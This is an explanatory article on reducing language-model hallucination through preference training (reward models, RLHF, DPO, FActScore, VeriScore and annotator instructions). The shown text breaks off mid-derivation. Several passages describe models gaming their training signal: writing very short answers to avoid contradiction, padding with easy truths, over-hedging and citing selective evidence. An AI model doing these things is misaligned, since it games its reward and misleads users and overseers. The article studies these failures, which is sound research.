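# Training language models against hallucination with human and automatic preferences

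## Hallucination, preference pairs and how a model learns from them

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Much of what it writes is right, but some is wrong and reads just as fluently. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, meaning statements presented as fact that are false or that the relevant source does not support.

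One way to reduce hallucinations is to train a model on comparisons between answers. A person or a program looks at two answers to the same question and marks the better-supported one. Training then makes that answer more probable relative to the other. This is a form of post-training, which developers do after a model has learned from a large body of text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. He describes preference tuning as largely about style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Using it to reduce hallucination requires basing preferences on evidence, so someone has to decide what counts as evidence.

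### Grounded and factual

A statement is *grounded* if a named source supports it. The source may be a supplied document, an image or retrieved reference text. A statement is *factual* if it is true of the world, whether or not a supplied document contains it.

A statement is usually both factual and grounded or neither, but it can be one without the other when the source is wrong. In an example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, the Games took place. The model answers "Paris", which is factual but ungrounded. *HalluLens* counts this answer as a hallucination because the user asked about the document. "Mars" would have been grounded, but false as a statement about the world.

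Which property matters depends on the task, and researchers often leave the choice unstated. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) propose that anyone who measures hallucination should name the reference that counts as true, the part of it that the model can see, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. In their example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination, while one who works on general knowledge questions might not. A report that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" is therefore close to meaningless unless the reference is known.

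Bang and colleagues narrow the word further, reserving "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the user's input or the model's training data and treating factual error as a separate problem. On this view, if a model's training data ended in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games, it is out of date but has not hallucinated. The distinction has some merit because the two problems have different remedies. A model can learn to say "I don't know" without learning any new facts. But outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, and Bang and colleagues themselves build test questions from Wikipedia on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. Work on training tends to keep the broader sense of the word. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), for instance, targets statements that are factually incorrect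 or inconsistent with authoritative texts such as Wikipedia.

### Contradicting a source and adding to it

An ungrounded statement can conflict with its source or go beyond it. The distinction comes from research on summaries. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to examine one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, some written by journalists and the rest by four automatic systems. The researchers called a passage an *intrinsic* hallucination if it misrepresented material in the article, and *extrinsic* if it added material from outside it.

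One of the articles reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A system's summary mentioned "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic hallucination because the article describes Khan only as Goldsmith's likely rival. Another system dated the election to 2016, as did the journalist's own summary. The year is correct, but it is an extrinsic hallucination because it appears nowhere in the article.

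Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept additions of this kind when they are true, but over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample were wrong. That percentage should not be applied to current systems, which are far stronger than the ones they studied. But a checker who has only the article still cannot tell a true addition from a false one.

The meaning of "extrinsic" has also changed. Bang and colleagues use it for text inconsistent with the training data, so the extrinsic hallucinations reported in two papers may be different kinds of error.

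### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, the better marked "chosen" and the worse "rejected". Suppose the prompt asks for a short biography of Yo-Yo Ma. One answer says he is a cellist born in Paris, and the other says he is a flautist born in Paris. The first is the chosen answer. The pair does not record which claim led to that choice or how much better the chosen answer was.

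Annotators can also rank several answers at once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, they ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking yields a preference pair for every two answers in it, which makes 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine.

To learn from pairs, one needs an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$. The probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

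$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Only the difference counts: adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. A high score therefore does not certify that an answer is true, only that it should beat lower-scoring answers to the same prompt.

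A *reward model* is a network that estimates these scores. Developers typically take a language model and fit it with a final layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust its parameters $\phi$ to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. If annotators favour long and confident answers, the reward model will learn to score length and confidence.

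### RLHF and the penalty for straying

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The objective, in the form given by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

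Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts. The first term is the average reward. The second penalizes differences from the *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence in the penalty is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers that the model in training generates, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. If an answer is twenty times as probable as it was under the reference model, its log-ratio is about 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for that answer is about 0.3 points of reward.

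The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from. Without the penalty, the language model can start producing answers that score well for bad reasons, or repeat a few high-scoring ones.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) report a similar problem in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They used the same kind of objective with a verifier in place of the reward model. An answer received a reward of 1 if the verifier found no contradiction between it and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. In one comparison, when they set $\beta$ to 0.001, the model began to write very short answers, which contain few claims to contradict. At 0.003 the answers stayed informative. The reward can also encourage the model to guess if "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer.

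### Direct preference optimization

RLHF requires a separate reward model and a training loop in which the language model keeps generating new answers. Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimization (DPO), which requires neither.

Their derivation starts from a known result. For any reward $r$, the model that maximises the RLHF objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

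In words, the best model is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It involves a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

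The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to one prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it cancels. What remains involves only the two models' probabilities, which are easy to compute. Write $h(y)$ for an answer's log-ratio, $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training then gives the DPO loss:

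$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The symbols are:

- $x$, the prompt; $y_w$, the chosen answer; $y_l$, the rejected answer;
- $\mathcal{D}$, now the collection of preference pairs, with $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it;
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the probability under the frozen reference model;
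- $\beta$, the strength of the tie to the reference model;
- $\sigma$, the function from the Bradley-Terry formula, and $\log$, the natural logarithm.

Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that, for one preference pair, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected answer. The chosen answer is then about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected answer about one-twentieth as probable. The log-ratios differ by 5, which $\beta$ scales to a margin of 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, the loss is $-\log 0.62$, or about 0.47. At the start of training, the loss was 0.69 because the two models were identical and both log-ratios were zero.

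Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one and gives more weight to pairs the model still orders wrongly. In the example, the weight has fallen from 0.50 to 0.38. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one would also give a loss of 0.47, although the chosen answer would then be *less* probable than before training. Some variants of DPO address this weakness. The formula also works with whole answers, so if a pair differs in one false date and twenty points of phrasing, it trains the model on all of these differences together.

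### How FActScore and VeriScore check an answer

Choosing the better-supported of two answers requires a way to measure support. Tian and colleagues used an automatic score, FActScore, took the higher-scoring of two answers as the chosen one, and trained with DPO. Min, Krishna and colleagues had designed the score for biographies in *FActScore* (2023).

A biography mixes true and false statements, often within a sentence: 40% of ChatGPT's sentences contained both supported and unsupported information. Min and colleagues therefore check *claims*, short statements that each carry one piece of information. The automatic version works as follows:

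1. A language model splits each sentence of the answer into claims.
2. A search program fetches passages from Wikipedia for each claim. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, give the number as five.
3. A second language model receives the passages and the claim, followed by the question "True or False?"
4. The supported claims, divided by all the claims, give the answer's score.

For an answer $y$ with claims $\mathcal{A}_y$ and a source $\mathcal{C}$, the score is

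$$f(y) = \frac{|\{a \in \mathcal{A}_y : \mathcal{C} \text{ supports } a\}|}{|\mathcal{A}_y|},$$

where the vertical bars stand for the number of claims in a set. This share is the answer's *claim precision*. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts that it answers, leaving out those on which it abstains.

Human checkers, at about four dollars per biography, gave ChatGPT 58.3% and InstructGPT 42.5%. The best automatic variant for each system came within two points of the human figure. Changing the set-up seems to affect scores more than rankings, so comparing scores from different set-ups is risky. Lage and Ostermann replaced the commercial models in the procedure with open ones and scored the same biographies from ten systems. The order of the systems did not change, but GPT-4's score fell from 73.1 to 50.1.

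Strictly speaking, FActScore tests grounding in Wikipedia, but people use it as a stand-in for factuality. Wikipedia is good enough for this most of the time. Min and colleagues found an exception where Wikipedia was inconsistent. A system repeated a passage that credited the film-maker Sajid Nadiadwala with various awards for his debut as a director, but a Wikipedia table listed only one.

Biographies are also unusually easy to check. Other texts may include statements that no source will confirm, such as a comparison of a plant pigment to a superhero's cape. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore extracts only *verifiable* claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. The language model that extracts them receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that "his film credits" becomes a claim about a named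 person. *VERISCORE* then searches Google for each claim, and another model judges the claim against up to ten results.

VeriScore also takes account of how much an answer contains. If $S$ is the number of supported claims and $|C|$ the number of claims extracted, then

$$P = \frac{S}{|C|}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

with a score of zero when $S$ is zero. $P$ is claim precision. $K$ is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for quantity, and Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that models produced on that kind of prompt: 26 for biographies, 11 for a set of ordinary chatbot conversations. The metric remains in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5, though with $K$ as the median number of *supported* claims, a lower bar.

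"Unsupported" claims include those that the evidence contradicts and those for which it is inconclusive. Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims against search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the rest, often because a claim was too vague or because no result linked its parts. The error rate for these claims is about 3% if only contradicted claims count as errors and 45% if all unsupported claims do. VeriScore counts all unsupported claims, while the verifier that Chen and colleagues used as a reward checks for contradictions.

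### Precision can rise while coverage falls

*Coverage* is how much correct and relevant information an answer contains. Claim precision does not measure coverage. Two invented answers to a request for a short biography of Marie Curie illustrate this.

The long one reads: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She moved to Paris in 1891 and studied at the Sorbonne. She and her husband discovered polonium and radium. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics and won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. She died in Geneva in 1936." Two of its ten claims, the place and year of death, are wrong. The short one reads: "Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist born in Warsaw." All three of its claims are correct.

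| | Supported claims | All claims | Claim precision | $F_1@K$ with $K = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 8 | 10 | 80% | 0.89 |
| Short answer | 3 | 3 | 100% | 0.55 |

The short answer scores higher on claim precision, even though it omits the discoveries and both Nobel Prizes. If precision alone decided the preference pair, the short answer would be marked "chosen", and training on enough pairs like it would teach a model to say little. The long answer scores higher on $F_1@K$. This metric is still a crude measure of coverage because it counts supported claims regardless of their importance, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that it favours longer outputs. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of claims alongside FActScore.

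Those averages can also mislead because there are two ways to compute them. Suppose one answer has 1 supported claim out of 2, and another has 18 out of 20. The average of their precisions is 70%, but pooling the claims gives 19 out of 22, or 86%. The results differ because averaging gives every answer equal weight, while pooling gives every claim equal weight. Min and colleagues define FActScore as an average over answers, but Lage and Ostermann describe it as supported claims divided by total claims.

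Published tables mix the two ways of averaging. For one Llama-1 model, Tian and colleagues report averages of 13.78 correct and 12.16 incorrect claims per biography, which works out to 53.1% correct, but the percentage printed beside them is 56.8%. For most of their Llama-2 models, the printed percentage matches the ratio of the counts. Chen and colleagues report that biographies by their starting model contained an average of 8.8 correct claims out of 30.0, and 8.6 out of 13.6 after training. By those counts, the share of wrong claims fell from 70.7% to 36.8%, a relative cut of 48%. Their results table instead gives a fall from 76.2% to 45.8%, a relative cut of 40%. Different averaging most likely explains the discrepancy. The improvement is large either way, but the eight-point difference between the two relative cuts is more than enough to reverse the ranking of two methods whose results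 were averaged differently.

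## What annotators are asked to judge

FActScore and VeriScore come with a definition of support built in. Researchers who use human annotators have to write one, and a small change in the wording can change which of two answers ends up as "chosen". Four forms of the question are common:

- Which answer is better overall?
- How accurate is the answer, how much of the important information does it cover, and how easy is it to follow?
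- Is the answer a plausible reply, and does the evidence quoted beside it show that it is true?
- Does the answer contain anything that is absent from the input?

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind tried all four, usually several at a time, and published much of the wording. Annotators often answered detailed questions about support, but the companies did not use those answers in training.

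### Summaries and the overall preference

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on human comparisons of summaries. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the company had asked annotators only to ensure accuracy. The annotators preferred sentences copied whole from the source, so the model learned to copy. The instruction worked in the narrow sense that copied sentences are about as well grounded as text can be, but it left out most of what makes a summary useful.

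In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried again at OpenAI with a fuller description of a good summary. They used Reddit posts, about two thirds of them on relationships, and summaries of fewer than 48 tokens. They defined a good summary as one that conveys the post faithfully to someone who can read only the summary.

Annotators first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they took it to mean. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who knew the story would miss. Then they read the post, compared two summaries and rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. The instructions listed six qualities, with more weight on those near the top: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Stiennon and colleagues gave no rule for trading one quality against another and told annotators they would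 learn this through practice and feedback.

One comparison published by Stiennon and colleagues shows how hard these judgments could be. In the post, a woman is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, she is afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law, and her bridal party is hard to organise. Summary A reports that she doubts whether to try on dresses and whether her bridal party can get things done. Summary B reports only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law. The researchers considered A inaccurate, because she never expresses doubt about trying on dresses, and B accurate but far from the essence of the post. Four annotators chose A and three chose B. The researchers picked this case for its difficulty, so it is not typical. But they usually collected one judgment per comparison, so a single annotator could have labelled either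 summary as the better one in the training data.

For evaluation, they also used the second form of the question. Annotators rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. For accuracy, a summary could score at most 5 if it included any detail that the post did not mention or that contradicted the post, and a substantial detail of this kind lowered the score to 4. For coverage, a summary that lacked one important piece of information scored 4.

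The model trained on preferences beat the supervised model, which had learned from human-written summaries, on all four ratings, with the largest gain in coverage. The bigger of the two preference-trained models, with 6.7 billion parameters, earned a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, against 20% for its supervised counterpart and 23% for the summaries that Reddit users had written. Some of the improvement came from length. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a post on the same study, explains that annotators tended to prefer longer summaries and that the models came to write the longest ones the task allowed. The bigger model won 70% of comparisons against the human-written summaries, or 65% after adjusting for length. Annotators still found some of its summaries inaccurate.

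Overall preferences partly reflect accuracy. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their larger reward model scored the original above the altered version 97.2% of the time. It was less reliable when accuracy and length favored different summaries. Annotators had edited some summaries to improve them. When the edit also shortened the summary, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time because it had learned the annotators' preference for longer summaries and exaggerated it.

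### WebGPT and unsupported information

An annotator needs only the post to check a summary, but might need an afternoon of research to check an answer to an open question, such as why some words count as swearing. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) reduced this work by having the model collect its own evidence. They trained versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, to search the web, quote passages and write an answer that cited them. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

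Annotators saw a question and two answers, each with its references. In the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy the references were and marked whether each claim was supported and relevant. They then compared the answers on several points, including unsupported information and coherence, and finally rated overall usefulness. Each comparison used five options, from "A much better" to "B much better". The whole task took about ten minutes on average. For most of the project, however, nearly every step except the final usefulness rating was optional 90% of the time.

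A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Annotators did not have to do any research of their own, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be difficult and subjective. For the final rating, the instructions gave a rough order of priority:

1. whether the answer contains unsupported information;
2. whether it answers the core question;
3. whether it adds other helpful information;
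4. how coherent it is, and whether it has citation errors;
5. how much irrelevant information it contains, which could move up the list in extreme cases.

Support, which had been third in the summarization instructions, now came first. Nakano and colleagues then left most of the detail unused. They trained the reward model only on the final rating and merged "much better" with "better", which reduced each ten-minute comparison to one of three labels. They also tried training the model to predict some of the other judgments, but its accuracy on new comparisons did not improve much.

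In 56% of comparisons, annotators preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to those written by people using the same browser, and they rated the two about equal for factual accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, 75% of the model's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. Nakano and colleagues did not measure the hallucination rate directly because annotators had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations, so the evidence that this order of priorities reduced hallucination is indirect.

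A second experiment used much shorter instructions. Nakano and colleagues removed the references from WebGPT's answers and compared the answers with the highest-voted ones on Reddit. Annotators who had never seen the long instructions judged which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow and which would help the questioner more. They could check facts with a search engine. They preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time, but Nakano and colleagues trusted the 56% result more, partly because short instructions make it hard to know why an annotator preferred an answer.

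### GopherCite and the two boxes

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind built GopherCite from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and describe it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. Each answer came with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. Annotators compared two answers to the same question, and an answer could win only if its quotation supported it. They saw the question and both answers, each with its quotation and the title of the page, and were told not to look anything up.

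Annotators could tick two boxes for each answer. An answer was *plausible* if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, which ruled out anything incoherent or off-topic. It was *supported* if the quotation was enough "to convince you that the whole answer is true". An answer was not supported if confirming it took any further information, or if the annotator knew it was false.

If only one answer earned both ticks, the annotator had to prefer it. Otherwise the annotator could choose freely, and the suggested grounds were helpfulness, brevity and natural English. The first rule is much stricter than WebGPT's rough order of priorities, since it made annotators prefer a dull answer that earned both ticks to a rich one with a single unsupported detail.

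Menick and colleagues also used the judgments about support in training. They used only answers with both ticks as examples for supervised fine-tuning. They then trained a reward model on 33,242 comparisons to predict both the preference and whether an answer would earn both ticks. The table gives the percentage of answers that earned both ticks in the final evaluation.

| | Short factual questions | Explanatory questions |
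|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| After reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Best set-up, with the reward model picking from many answers | 80.0% | 66.9% |

The tests had only 115 and 121 questions, so the margins of error are about six to eight percentage points. Human-written answers to the short questions, paired with the paragraphs they came from, scored 83.5%, too close to GopherCite's 80.0% to show a real difference. GopherCite could also abstain based on the reward model's score. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers to the short questions and more than 80% of its explanations earned both ticks.

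An answer can be supported by its quotation and still be false, as GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA show. Annotators rated 59.3% of its answers to these questions both plausible and supported. Other annotators, who saw the answers without the quotations but with a list of known correct and incorrect answers, rated only 22.2% true and informative, close to the original Gopher's 21.2%. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan, so its answer was grounded in a way but not factual. Menick and colleagues point out that the format encourages such answers, because a true answer has nothing to quote if no web page denies that Red Bull makes people grow wings.

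In another comparison, which had no "supported" box, annotators chose between GopherCite's answers and popular Reddit answers that included links. Each answer and its source were merged into a single text. Annotators preferred GopherCite's answers 42.9% of the time, and they often chose based on how an answer was structured rather than on its content.

### InstructGPT and the order of priorities

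InstructGPT had to handle whatever OpenAI's customers typed in, from brainstorming to summaries, so most answers came with no evidence to check. In the final evaluation, annotators rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it. One question was whether the answer contained hallucination, which the researchers defined as making up information on *closed-domain* tasks, those such as summarization where the answer should draw only on the input.

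An appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reprints part of the instructions for that evaluation. Annotators were to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. "Truthful" covered both groundedness and factuality. A summary should not add details to its source, and no answer should state clear falsehoods about the world or mislead the user. In most cases annotators were to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. They could prefer the more helpful one if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and if the task was not in a high-stakes field such as medicine or law.

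Annotators followed those rules when grading the finished InstructGPT model, but when labelling its training data they had put helpfulness first, above truthfulness. The researchers explain that any other order would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later.

The results on hallucination are less flattering than the usual summary of them. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the post that announced the models in January 2022, includes these figures:

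| | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate on customers' prompts (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

InstructGPT hallucinated less than half as often as GPT-3, which is the comparison the post makes in its text. But it hallucinated more than twice as often as the supervised model that RLHF started from, which had learned only from example answers. On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT did better than both. So in this case, the model was more factual on trick questions after preference training, but less grounded.

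One obvious possible explanation for the loss is that the training labels put helpfulness first. A complete-looking summary with an invented detail can easily seem more helpful than a thin one. The reward model learned only from the ranking, so a "yes" to the hallucination question had no effect of its own. Another possible explanation is that the example answers for the supervised model were short, averaging 38 tokens on prompts written by annotators and 88 on customers' prompts. A model that learns to be brief has fewer opportunities to invent. No published experiment separates the two explanations.

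None of these projects isolated the effect of the wording. They differ in tasks, models and annotators as well as in their questions. The InstructGPT researchers called for more study of how different instructions affect the data and the resulting model.

### One passage, three answers

An invented example makes the effect of the question easier to see. The passage reads: "The Linden Harbour Museum closed in March 2019 after a burst pipe flooded its ground floor. It reopened in June 2021. Repairs cost £2.4 million, and the city paid half." A user asks why the museum closed and who paid for the repairs. There are three answers:

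- Answer A: "A burst pipe flooded the ground floor. Repairs cost £2.4 million, half paid by the city and half by the museum's insurer."
- Answer B: "A burst pipe flooded the ground floor."
- Answer C: "I don't know."

The insurer in answer A is invented. It is a reasonable guess and may even be right, but it is not in the passage.

If annotators are asked only which answer is better overall, they will probably choose A. It deals with both parts of the user's question and reads well, and a hurried annotator may not notice the insurer.

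Separate ratings don't determine a winner until someone decides how to weigh them. On the scales from the summarization study, A scores 4 for accuracy because the invented payer is a substantial detail. B scores 4 for coverage because it leaves out who paid. If the scale is read literally, C scores 7 for accuracy because it makes no incorrect statement.

| | Coherence | Accuracy | Coverage | Total | Total with accuracy doubled | Total with coverage doubled |
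|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4 | 7 | 18 | 22 | 25 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 4 | 18 | 25 | 22 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 1 | 15 | 22 | 16 |

With equal weights, A and B tie. Doubling the weight of accuracy puts B first and leaves "I don't know" tied with A, while doubling the weight of coverage puts A first. A also comes first with equal weights if the annotator considers the insurer a minor detail and gives A a 5 for accuracy.

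With the passage serving as the quotation, B does best on GopherCite's boxes. A cannot earn both ticks because the passage does not support all of it, and C cannot because it makes no claim for the passage to support. GopherCite's annotators would not have met an answer like C in the training comparisons, because Menick and colleagues trained the model always to answer and added abstention afterwards with a cut-off on the reward model's score.

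With the last form of the question, whether the answer contains anything absent from the passage, annotators reject A but must judge B and C the same. Training on this question alone therefore doesn't reward a model more for a correct partial answer than for "I don't know".

Rules for settling conflicts can change the result again. Applied strictly, WebGPT's order puts B first and C second, because unsupported information is the first criterion and only A contains any. Few annotators would want to rank "I don't know" above A here, which may be one reason to call the order rough. Under the rules for InstructGPT's final evaluation, an annotator could defend either A or B. A wins if it seems much more helpful and the detail about the insurer seems only a slight lapse. If the passage were about the dose of a medicine, the exception for helpfulness would not apply and B would win.

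Each of these judgments can become a preference pair. Training then favours filling a gap with a likely guess if A is "chosen", or saying only what the evidence supports if B is.

### Cases that the instructions have to settle

The four projects differ most clearly in how they treat true but unsupported statements. Someone asked GopherCite for a town in West Yorkshire, on the river Aire, that is home to a rugby league team. It answered "Castleford" and quoted a sentence about the town's team. The answer is right, but annotators marked it unsupported because the quotation does not place Castleford in West Yorkshire or on the Aire. WebGPT's allowance for common knowledge might have covered the missing facts, but what counts as common knowledge depends on the annotator. The InstructGPT instructions welcomed outside facts in general, but not in a summary.

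Strict rules can penalize human writing too. Stiennon and colleagues investigated why their annotators often preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the highlights the news site had published with it. They examined 20 cases with a large gap in scores and found that in ten, the highlights contained information that was not in the article, which annotators treated as made up. Where the instructions allow, annotators can use a separate label for "not in the source but apparently true" instead of marking such a statement as either fully supported or false.

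Answers can also become outdated. Under the short WebGPT instructions, an answer counted as accurate if it had been accurate at any time in the previous ten years, so Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all acceptable as the current US president. This was fair to old Reddit answers, but it would be a poor rule for training a model that people use for news.

*Omissions* in a summary are important facts missing from the source material it covers, while omissions in an answer are parts of the question it leaves out. GopherCite's annotators had to check that the evidence supported the whole answer, but were not explicitly told to check that the answer addressed the whole question. Answer B in the museum example benefits from this gap. Some omissions also count as accuracy problems, because a selection of true statements can mislead. Stiennon and colleagues reserved their top accuracy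 mark for summaries without misleading implications. Nakano and colleagues also worried about selective evidence, since a model that has to persuade annotators with references has an incentive to pick the convincing ones and ignore the rest.

Annotators can easily reward *hedging* by accident. The InstructGPT researchers told annotators to favour epistemic humility, meaning honesty about uncertainty, and suspected that this made the model hedge too much. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several possibilities, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. The researchers' instructions for the final evaluation contain a better test. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, an answer should correct the false premise rather than call the matter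 unclear. Hedging is therefore good only where the evidence is uncertain, and annotators have to look at the evidence to know whether it is.

Full abstention raises the same problem. In the TruthfulQA instructions that Menick and colleagues wrote for their annotators, "I don't know" counts as truthful but not informative. This is sensible as long as both ratings count, because a model judged on truthfulness alone could earn a perfect score without answering anything. According to Nakano and colleagues, the largest version of GPT-3 answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the TruthfulQA questions when its prompt encouraged it to decline if unsure.

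*Irrelevant truths* pass any test of support alone. GopherCite answered that strawberries have their seeds on the outside because they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside, and it supplied a matching quotation. Annotators marked the answer "supported" but not "plausible", since it explains nothing. WebGPT's annotators marked the relevance of each claim separately but gave irrelevance the lowest priority in the final rating. That leaves room for padding, which can also raise claim precision, because adding easy true statements lowers the proportion of false ones.

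*Ties* need an instruction for annotators and a rule for training. Menick and colleagues asked annotators to look for a reason to prefer one answer, but also offered "both good", "both bad" and "genuinely unsure". The InstructGPT instructions covered a narrower case, where two answers were similarly helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways. Annotators were to give the lower rank to the answer more likely to harm a user, and to mark a tie if they couldn't tell which that was.

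A tie does not fit a format that demands a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. One can drop it or, as both WebGPT and GopherCite did, train the reward model to predict a 50% chance of either answer winning. If $d$ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tied pair is then

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d).$$

The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart. Training on ties therefore pulls the scores together, whether both answers were excellent or both were full of invented details. GopherCite's boxes record this difference, because good answers get both ticks and answers with invented details do not.

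## Labelling whole answers, sentences or single facts

A preference pair records one verdict on each answer, although most long answers mix true and false statements. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, had Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, write eight answers to each finance question from supplied evidence. At least one of the eight contained a hallucination 94.7% of the time, but hallucinations made up only 2.77% of an answer's tokens on average. Marking such an answer "rejected" penalizes about 35 harmless tokens for every wrong one.

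### How one label reaches every sentence

A model writes an answer in order, so the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its sentences, each given the prompt and the sentences before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, use this to expand the log-ratio in the DPO loss. For an answer $y$ with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_N$,

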